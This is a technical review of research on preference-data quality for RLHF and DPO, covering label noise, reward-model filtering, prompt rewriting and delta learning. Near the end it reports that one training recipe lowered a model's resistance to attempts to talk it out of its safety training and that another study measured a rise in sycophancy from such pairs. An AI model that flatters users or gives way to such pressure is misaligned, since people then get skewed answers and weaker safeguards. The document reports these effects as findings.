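Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed three measures of a preference dataset: scale, label noise and information content. They applied these measures to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and SafeRLHF, whose pairs are labeled for helpfulness and safety. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

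Scale is the gain in accuracy when the training set doubles. On held-out pairs, accuracy rose most with SafeRLHF, by 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, and larger models gained less than smaller ones. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably because of the safety questions, where SafeRLHF did best at every size. UltraFeedback did best on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning, so a dataset's fit to the task predicted performance better than its size did.

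To measure sensitivity to label noise, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. With 30% swapped, 14 of the 16 reward models kept 89% to 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate how well the models withstood the noise, because guessing is right half the time. A model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. The worst result was 79%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, which would mean an accuracy of 55% if its best was 70%.

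Accuracy survives noise for a simple reason. Let $q$ be the probability that a judge prefers the first response and $p$ the share of labels swapped. The noisy labels favour that response with probability

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q) = \tfrac12 + (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $p$ is below 0.5, $q'$ and $q$ are on the same side of 0.5. With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, $q'$ is 0.66, so a reward model trained on enough noisy pairs still picks the right response. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues observed this effect in practice, with predicted probabilities clustering around 0.5. The smaller gap doesn't change accuracy, but reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap, so the reward model has less influence on the language model under the same KL penalty.

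Information content is the only one of the three measures that doesn't require training a reward model. A small model turns each response in a pair into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how alike the responses are. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues trained models on pairs with similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on a random sample of the same size. Using the dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

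These measures are better for diagnosing one dataset than for ranking several, and the study didn't test whether they predict how well a trained language model performs. Its most practical suggestion is that anyone releasing a dataset should report how much the full dataset adds over 10% to 25% of it.

### Checking every pair with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues labelled every pair in the five datasets they compared. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, assigned each prompt one of 12 task categories, a difficulty rating from very easy to very hard, and a quality rating from very poor to excellent. The quality rating measures how clear, specific and well structured the prompt is. FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, then scored the chosen and rejected responses.

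The judge rated more than 75% of prompts good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where 35% were average or worse. Higher-rated prompts generally had higher-scoring chosen responses.

In TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the ORPO mix, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher reward score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the code dataset, where the rejected responses contain deliberate bugs.

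Djuhera and colleagues then dropped the pairs on which FsfairX's ranking differed from the label and retrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows how much the average over 14 benchmarks rose.

| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +0.98 | +0.92 |
| ORPO mix | +0.87 | +0.57 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.46 | +0.65 |
| HelpSteer2 | +0.92 | +1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.46 | +0.71 |

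Each gain is small, but all ten results improved with less data. If the filter had no effect and the runs were independent, that would happen about once in a thousand tries. The benchmarks check answers without a reward model, so FsfairX did not both filter the data and score the results. A control that dropped the same number of pairs at random would have made the evidence stronger.

### What a disagreement means

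The paper calls FsfairX independent, which is only partly true. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained it on about 849,000 pairs, including 340,025 from UltraFeedback. The training data also included the first edition of HelpSteer and data from Argilla, a major source of the ORPO mix. TuluDPO also contains UltraFeedback data.

This overlap probably doesn't explain the disagreements, because training a reward model on a set of labels should make it agree with them more. But FsfairX was trained on GPT-4's judgments in UltraFeedback, so it may repeat GPT-4's mistakes and let mislabeled pairs through the filter. Dong and colleagues also removed pairs with small score differences before training, so FsfairX was trained on fewer close comparisons.

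Djuhera and colleagues scored TuluDPO and the ORPO mix with a second reward model and found a similar spread of score differences. This is weak support, because two reward models can produce the same spread while disagreeing about which pairs are wrong.

Dropping a pair can be sensible when the reward model disagrees with its label, even though the disagreement doesn't prove the label wrong. Suppose the labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 72.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%, which is within the range Djuhera and colleagues observed. They disagree on the other 25.5%, and the label is wrong in half of those pairs.

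Dropping the disputed pairs removes as many correct labels as incorrect ones, but it raises the share of correct labels from 85% to 97% because the reward model agrees with every label that remains. Flipping the disputed labels instead leaves the share at 85%, since every label then matches the reward model, which is right 85% of the time. Dropping helps less if the reward model and the original labeler tend to make the same mistakes.

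In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared dropping mislabeled pairs with flipping their labels. They cleaned four datasets with 13 methods, trained Llama 3 8B on each version with DPO, and had a separate reward model score the trained models' responses. The table shows the average scores when bad labels were identified by GPT-4o alone and by a majority vote of six public reward models.

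| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority vote, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Across all of Yeh and Li's methods, dropping pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts. Some were just greetings, and others asked for product descriptions without naming any products. Neither response to such a prompt is likely to be useful, so swapping the labels can't fix the pair.

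Dropping pairs by majority vote gave the best score on all four datasets with the first model. Yeh and Li then repeated the test on four more models. Dropping pairs raised the score for all five models on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, but in only five of the ten combinations of model and dataset on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Cleaning may matter more for HH-RLHF because its labels are noisier, as the results of Shen and colleagues also suggest.

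This evaluation is also somewhat circular, because one reward model graded data that other reward models had cleaned. GPT-4o also compared responses to 200 test prompts, and the models trained on voted data won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. Counting ties as successes raises these figures. Nobody has a set of preference pairs with known correct labels, so the study can't show how many of the dropped labels were wrong.

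### Building UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build UltraMix, a dataset meant to beat TuluDPO with fewer pairs. They made the first version as follows:

1. They kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was harder than "very easy", and whose chosen response scored higher than the rejected one.
2. From these, they dropped the pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset. For the code dataset, they kept only the top fifth, so that code wouldn't dominate the mix.
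3. They removed duplicate prompts, because TuluDPO and UltraFeedback share many.

This left 170,000 pairs. The Llama model trained on them got worse at code, maths and instruction following, so the team added 17,000 maths and code pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model. They then added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring responses, accepting prompts of only average quality.

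| Training data for Llama | Average of 14 | IFEval | HumanEval | MATH | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO (272,898 pairs) | 53.96 | 80.35 | 67.24 | 22.66 | 56.78 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 79.38 | 65.61 | 21.22 | 61.45 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 80.19 | 68.06 | 22.03 | 63.85 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 81.13 | 69.05 | 23.56 | 63.32 |

The first version's lead over TuluDPO depends on TruthfulQA, a test where even code-only preference data can raise scores. Without TruthfulQA, the first version averages 53.60 and TuluDPO averages 53.74. The final version averages 55.48 without it, which preserves most of its lead. On Qwen, the average over all 14 tests rose from 59.56 with TuluDPO to 60.48, 61.62 and 62.05 with the three versions.

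A simpler filter that removed the disputed pairs from TuluDPO beat the first UltraMix on Llama, with a score of 54.94, and tied with it on Qwen. The strict rules on prompt quality and response scores may have removed useful pairs along with bad ones.

The 3,000 pairs probably weren't the only change in the last step, so we can't tell how much of the 0.7-point rise in the average came from them. They make up less than 2% of the mix, and it would be surprising if they had caused the whole rise. According to the paper's breakdown by source, the step added about 11,700 pairs from TuluDPO and removed about 8,800 from UltraFeedback. Perhaps the removal of duplicates kept different copies of the prompts that the two datasets share.

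Djuhera and colleagues also left out parts of the recipe:

| Filters applied to the five datasets | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reward agreement only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Prompt quality only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Everything except reward agreement | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Full recipe | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Only the full recipe beat unfiltered TuluDPO. The result in the first row is puzzling, because the same filter had improved every dataset separately. Mixing all five brings in many pairs from weaker datasets, and the filter alone may not make up for that. A developer should therefore test a filter on the mix it will be used on.

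UltraMix's evaluation also has a weakness that better filtering can't fix. The team chose what to add after seeing which benchmark scores had dropped, then reported its success on the same benchmarks. The final version beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points on six other models, so the result isn't specific to Llama and Qwen, but the same benchmarks were used for all eight models. None of them covers safety, so the filters could have removed pairs that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the scores might not reflect the loss.

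### Should a developer drop the close calls?

Many filters use the margin, the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses. The argument for dropping pairs with small margins is that they are often mislabelled and teach the model little even when the label is right. The argument for keeping them is that a model has more to learn from a subtle difference than from an obvious one.

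Published results support both sides:

- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) split UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference in ratings. The pairs with small differences trained more slowly and gave worse results, yet the paper argues that dropping them can hurt.
- *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranked pairs by the loss of a trained model and kept the easiest. The best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion.
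- *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) does the reverse and selects the hardest pairs first.
- *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and found that small margins did poorly, but the widest possible margin wasn't best either. It worked better to take a rejected response two standard deviations below the average score than to take the very worst one.

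Djuhera and colleagues found that keeping only the 40% of HelpSteer3 pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered the average score on 12 benchmarks by about 0.9 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen. Keeping every pair whose label agreed with the reward model raised the average by about 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. The large-gap filter presumably left far fewer pairs, so the lost data may explain some of the difference.

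Part of the conflict comes from using one word for different quantities. A small gap in GPT-4's ratings means that an outside judge saw little difference between the responses. The implicit reward gap is instead the margin $m$ inside the DPO loss, and it measures how strongly a DPO-trained model has come to favour the chosen response. During training, each pair's influence on the update is proportional to

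$$w = \sigma(-m)$$

A pair that the model has already learned, with $m = 3$, has a weight of about 0.05. The weight rises to 0.5 at $m = 0$ and to about 0.95 at $m = -3$, where the model clearly favours the rejected response. DPO therefore already gives hard pairs the most weight. Some of these are the most useful pairs for training, but others are hard because their labels are wrong, and they train the model to prefer the worse response at nearly full weight.

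This makes selecting the hardest pairs first risky on noisy data. Ranking pairs from the lowest implicit gap upward puts those with negative gaps first, where the trained model prefers the rejected response. A reward-model filter would drop many of the same pairs. It seems safer to remove suspected errors first and then compare a few margin cut-offs on the model to be trained, since the best cut-off appears to depend on model size.

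### Rewriting weak prompts

Bad prompts can harm a model even when the recipe ignores the preference labels. In experiments for *Rufus-Air*, training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably hurt coding and other skills, so the final recipe uses only the 75,815 of 112,052 prompts that passed a validity check.

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, repair such prompts instead of dropping them. They first sampled many responses to 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts and found that clear prompts improved both the best and the worst responses. Their method then works as follows:

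1. The model being trained writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores them.
2. If the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven qualities, including clarity, completeness and safety, and explains what is wrong.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using that feedback, and the model writes two new responses.
4. The cycle repeats up to three times, after which the higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one.

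Each rewrite costs about $0.0026, so three rounds on all of the experiment's 32,000 prompts would cost about $250. The table shows how Llama 3 8B trained with DPO scored on two chat tests graded by LLM judges. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for response length.

| Training data | MT-Bench win rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 39.7% | 11.9% |
| Low-reward pairs dropped | 34.1% | 9.0% |
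| Prompts paraphrased | 33.8% | 9.8% |
| Responses improved, prompts unchanged | 38.1% | 11.8% |
| Weak prompts rewritten | 47.8% | 18.8% |

The poor result for dropping pairs with low-scoring responses does not necessarily contradict the gains that Djuhera and colleagues reported from dropping pairs with doubtful labels. A reward model had also assigned all the labels in this experiment, so there were no disputed labels to find.

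The size of the gain depends on the reward model. When a different reward model chose the preferred responses, rewriting raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 11.7% to 13.9%, a gain of 2.2 points instead of 6.9. In three setups where the model generated new training data as it improved, the win rate rose by only 0.3 to 0.7 points, and some other scores fell, often on tasks that require a strict output format.

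The human checks were small. On 30 examples, the reward model's decision whether to rewrite a prompt matched the majority of three annotators 77% of the time, and its preference labels matched 71% of the time. In a separate check, people judged that 88% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task. Because real users will still send vague prompts, a developer who rewrites all the vague prompts in a training set should test whether the model still asks for missing details. Neither chat test is designed to measure this.

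## What makes a pair of responses useful for training?

A preference pair helps most when its chosen response is at least about as good as the model's own answers and is clearly better than the rejected one in ways the developer wants the model to learn. Researchers disagree about whether the quality of the chosen response or the difference between the two matters more. In some experiments, most of the benefit came from better chosen responses, while in others, two weak responses improved a stronger model because one was better than the other. Pairs of weak responses are easy to make and need no judge, but they can fail when the responses also differ consistently in length or style.

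### The case for better chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response matters most. For each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, the researchers gathered five responses and ranked them with a reward model. They then ran DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with different pairings of these responses and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7.

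| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by up to 10.7. But a better chosen response also widens the gap to the rejected one, so both the quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap vary in the lower half of the table.

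In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the chosen responses' quality from that of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. They built datasets that kept either the average gap or the quality of the chosen responses roughly constant, as measured by the reward model's scores.

| Comparison | Rise in chosen score | Rise in gap | AlpacaEval 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
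| Better chosen responses, large gaps | 2.17 | 0.09 | +8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, small gaps | 3.03 | −0.15 | +7.1 |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses (first set) | 0 | 1.62 | +1.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses (second set) | 0 | 3.17 | +0.8 |

Each extra point of quality in the chosen response added 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval, while each extra point in the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses added less than one. This is good evidence that a developer who already has a reasonable gap should work on improving the chosen response.

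However, the chosen responses in this study were good enough for the model to copy. Plain SFT on the best responses scored 35.8, almost as high as DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the chosen response is worse than the model's own answers.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues tested that case. Their delta learning hypothesis is that such a pair can improve the model even when imitating the better response would make the model worse.

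The simplest test counted bold section headings and treated answers with more of them as better. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | none used | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | none used | 2.9 |
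| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it produced, as expected. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, although no answer in the training data had more than three. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the effect came from the difference in headings within each pair.

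The result also shows that DPO can push a behavior too far. The model learned to use more headings but not when to stop, so it turned nearly every word into a heading.

Geng and colleagues also tested differences in overall quality, which is harder to measure than the number of headings. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is too small to rely on by itself, but the score was 1.1 points lower when the labels were reversed.

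A test with an older dataset, UltraFeedback, gave a similar pattern. It used only responses from models weaker than the Llama 3 models. SFT on the chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

### Why the difference can point the right way

A formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain both sets of results. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, and suppose that the two responses in each pair are independent draws. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

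$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training makes a response more likely if it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, even if it is rare among the chosen ones.

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the model starts by being right 70% of the time. The chosen answers are right 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. With $\beta = 1$, right answers get a weight of 0.7 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.05, and wrong answers get 0.3 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.20. The trained model is right 1.05/1.25 = 84% of the time, more often than the original model or either source of data.

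Now suppose the rejected answers come from the model itself, so they are right 70% of the time. The weights become 0.7 × 0.6/0.7 = 0.6 and 0.3 × 0.4/0.3 = 0.4, and the trained model is right 60% of the time, the same as the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen answers set the limit. The same formula therefore allows delta learning, provided the rejected answers are worse than the chosen ones.

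This is more complicated for real models, because training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum and a language model can only favour "right answers" as a group if it can detect what they have in common.

Geng and colleagues proved a related result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts points into two classes. Each classifier has a direction in a space of many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. A student classifier learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Where the teachers agree, their labels cancel out. Where they disagree, the average update follows the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker one's:

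$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The stronger teacher points more towards the truth, so some of the true direction survives the subtraction. The teachers' errors survive too, but in many dimensions they are mostly unrelated to the student's errors and do little harm at first. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with the true direction. Training can improve the student if

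$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the update reinforces the errors the student already makes.

A student that is 80% accurate has a cosine of about 0.81, and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate have cosines of about 0.59 and 0.31. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

The proof explains the direction of the change better than its size. If the errors of all three classifiers in this example are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training four times as far lowers it to about 79%. Language models have gained much more than this from weak pairs.

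### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The largest experiment by Geng and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts and starting model but replaced the responses and did not use GPT-4o's ratings. One small model generated every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family generated every rejected one. The table gives averages over 11 tests.

| Preference data | Average of the model writing chosen responses | Average after DPO |
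|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

Training on responses from the best pair of small models worked as well as training on the original data. Its lead of 0.4 points comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval, and without that test both trained models average 66.1. Generating the new responses took about 6% as much computation as generating the originals, and not using a judge saved more.

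GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and those from Qwen 2.5 3B only 3.98. But the Qwen model scored 63.1 on competition maths, about twice the starting model's 31.2, so good chosen responses might explain some of the improvement in maths. The Llama pair gives cleaner evidence, because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on a test of school maths problems, slightly below the starting model's 76.0, yet training on its pairs raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

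To find out how large the gap should be, they trained a model on every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same pattern.

The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to about the starting model's own level. Chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was 11 points weaker than the starting model, produced smaller gains. From the 3B model upwards, stronger chosen responses added little. This comparison used the best dataset for each model that supplied chosen responses, which should have favoured the larger models because they had more possible partners, so the levelling-off is more convincing.

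Training made the model worse with two pairings, which both used a 72B model for the chosen responses and a 32B or 14B model for the rejected ones. Even the rejected responses came from a model much stronger than the one being trained. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

A larger model isn't better in every way, either. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 57.6% of attempts to talk it out of its safety training, while the 1.5B model resisted 71.1%. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's lowered its resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%, below the 79.1% it had after training on the original data. The rule had probably marked the wrong responses as chosen for this behaviour. The rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured came from pairs made by the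 same rule.

### How Olmo 3 used the method

Ettinger and colleagues chose delta learning for their reasoning model partly because few open models published their reasoning. Choosing pairs with a judge requires a varied pool of responses, while delta learning requires only two models. The table shows averages over ten tests for a development version with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Average |
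|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The fall after more SFT is surprising because the chosen responses came from a model that scored 13 points higher. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 had already learned from better examples in its first round of SFT. A model's test scores are therefore an imperfect guide to whether its responses are worth imitating.

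DPO raised the score on a set of 2025 competition maths problems from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2.

For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the team could also use a judge. They first updated the older method of rating responses from a pool of models, using a newer judge and stronger models. The result was no better than their previous preference data, which averaged 55.5. They concluded that all the responses were now so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed, so they made the rejected ones worse.

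| Preference data | Average of nine tests | Competition maths | Precise instructions | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| Judged pairs, newer judge and models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
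| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

Lowering the quality of the rejected responses raised the average by 2.0 points. This is hard to explain if only the chosen response matters.

Models also seem to learn different things from the judged pairs and the Qwen3 pairs. Training on the Qwen3 pairs gave better results on maths, training on the judged pairs gave better results on following precise instructions, and combining them kept both strengths. Much of the combination's overall lead comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, where it scored 13 points higher than either kind of pair alone. Without that test, its lead shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.0 over the Qwen3 pairs, and from 3.0 to 1.6 over the judged pairs. Combining them still looks worthwhile, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

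Ettinger and colleagues found that, across both kinds of pair, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of cases, and that models trained on the pairs became wordy. For chat and multi-turn conversations, they therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some maths scores, but in informal trials the team almost always preferred the shorter answers.

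### When a model learns its teachers' habits

Length is only one habit that can distinguish two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such habits are a systematic weakness of using just two models to write the responses.

Take a feature of style, such as bulleted lists. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's answers that have it, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected model. Someone who sees only this feature tries to guess which response in a pair is the chosen one. They pick the response with bullets, and toss a coin if both or neither have them. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

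$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Acc} &= p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]\\ &= \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c-p_r)\end{aligned}$$

The first term covers pairs where only the chosen response has bullets, and the bracket covers the coin tosses. If the rejected model uses bullets more often, the guesser can reverse the rule, so in general

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

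Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullets in 80% of its answers, and the model that writes the rejected responses uses them in 30%. Only the chosen response has bullets in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. Both responses have bullets in 24% of pairs and neither does in 14%, and a random guess is right in half of these, or 19% of all pairs. A model in training can therefore get 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs right by favoring responses with bullets, without learning anything about quality.

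Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the habit stays the same. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the 80% and 30% apply to maths prompts and the figures are reversed for an equal number of chat prompts, each model uses bullets 55% of the time overall. Bullet use then looks unrelated to the labels across the whole dataset, but within each subject it is still enough to guess 75% of them correctly.

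When the responses come from many models, a model that uses a lot of bullets writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so any advantage for bullets tends to cancel out. It won't cancel completely if better models use more bullets or if the judge favors bullets.

To test the argument, Curci and colleagues started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which contains responses from many models, rated by a judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of two models at a time, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen. They also sorted nine models into three tiers by test scores and, without using a judge, always took the chosen response from the higher tier. The table shows changes in average scores, over four tests for OLMo 2 1B and seven for the others.

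| Model trained | Original data | Average of five two-model datasets | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B (after SFT) | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The original data gave the best results every time, and using nine models made up part of the difference for three of the four models tested. The rest of the difference may come from the judge, which the nine-model data also lacked.

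The responses contained shortcuts of the kind the formula describes. When Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier that used only formatting could still tell their answers to maths problems apart. Given one answer from each model, it ranked them correctly about 83% of the time, and for another pair of models it was right essentially every time.

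During training, the models also learned to rank the two-model pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original pairs, but they didn't do better on the tests. This is consistent with the models using style as a shortcut, but a wide gap in real quality would also make pairs easy to rank. Curci and colleagues didn't test this directly by removing the style differences and retraining.

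Poor training settings probably don't explain the whole result, because the researchers also tried lower learning rates after the two-model data did badly at the usual ones.

### Gaps in reasoning

For reasoning models, "better" could mean a correct final answer or a better argument. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied both using DPO on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family.

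The first comparison was between weak and strong sources of maths responses. The weak pairs preferred responses from a 7B model called s1 to those from its 3B sibling, without checking whether the answers were correct. The strong pairs preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, both from DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model. Both improved the Nemotron model by similar amounts. SFT on the s1 responses made the model worse, while SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 responses helped, as delta learning would predict.

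They then kept the 3B model's rejected responses and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models. Maths scores barely changed, but scores on science and coding, which the training data didn't cover, rose steadily. This can't settle the dispute about quality and gap, because each stronger model increased both the quality of the chosen responses and the gap between them and the rejected ones.

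Correct final answers mattered less than expected. Lee and colleagues used one model's solutions to the same 3,500 problems to form four kinds of pair, listed here with the preferred solution first: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. The starting model averaged 71.1 on maths, and the four trained models scored between 71.9 and 73.0. Right over wrong scored highest, but even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped slightly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from running DPO on solutions of this kind, regardless of which are correct. Pairs with random labels would have helped test this.

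Finally, the researchers looked for the most useful pairs within a set of 16,500. An LLM judge rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether it used the facts of the problem correctly and whether each step followed from the last. The researchers then trained models on only the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap between the two solutions' ratings on one quality. These models did about as well as the model trained on all 16,500 pairs. On hard maths problems, the model trained on the full set scored 60%, and each model trained on 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that.

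The gap between two responses in how well their steps followed from one another was the most reliable guide to a pair's usefulness, though this quality is hard to separate from the others. Of the top 1,000 pairs by this measure, 87% were also in the top 1,000 by the soundness of the overall strategy. Lee and colleagues also didn't train on 5,000 random pairs, so careful selection may matter less than the result suggests. Djuhera and colleagues found that keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps in HelpSteer3 lowered scores, so selecting pairs by large gaps may not carry over from reasoning to chat data.

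### How far the findings can be reconciled

The groups disagree partly because they tested different responses. Pan and colleagues used chosen responses that were worth imitating and pairs that already had a real gap in quality, so it makes sense that widening the gap added little. Geng and colleagues also found that wider gaps stop helping after a point. Both sets of results fit the rule that the chosen response must be clearly better than the rejected one and not much worse than the model's own answers.

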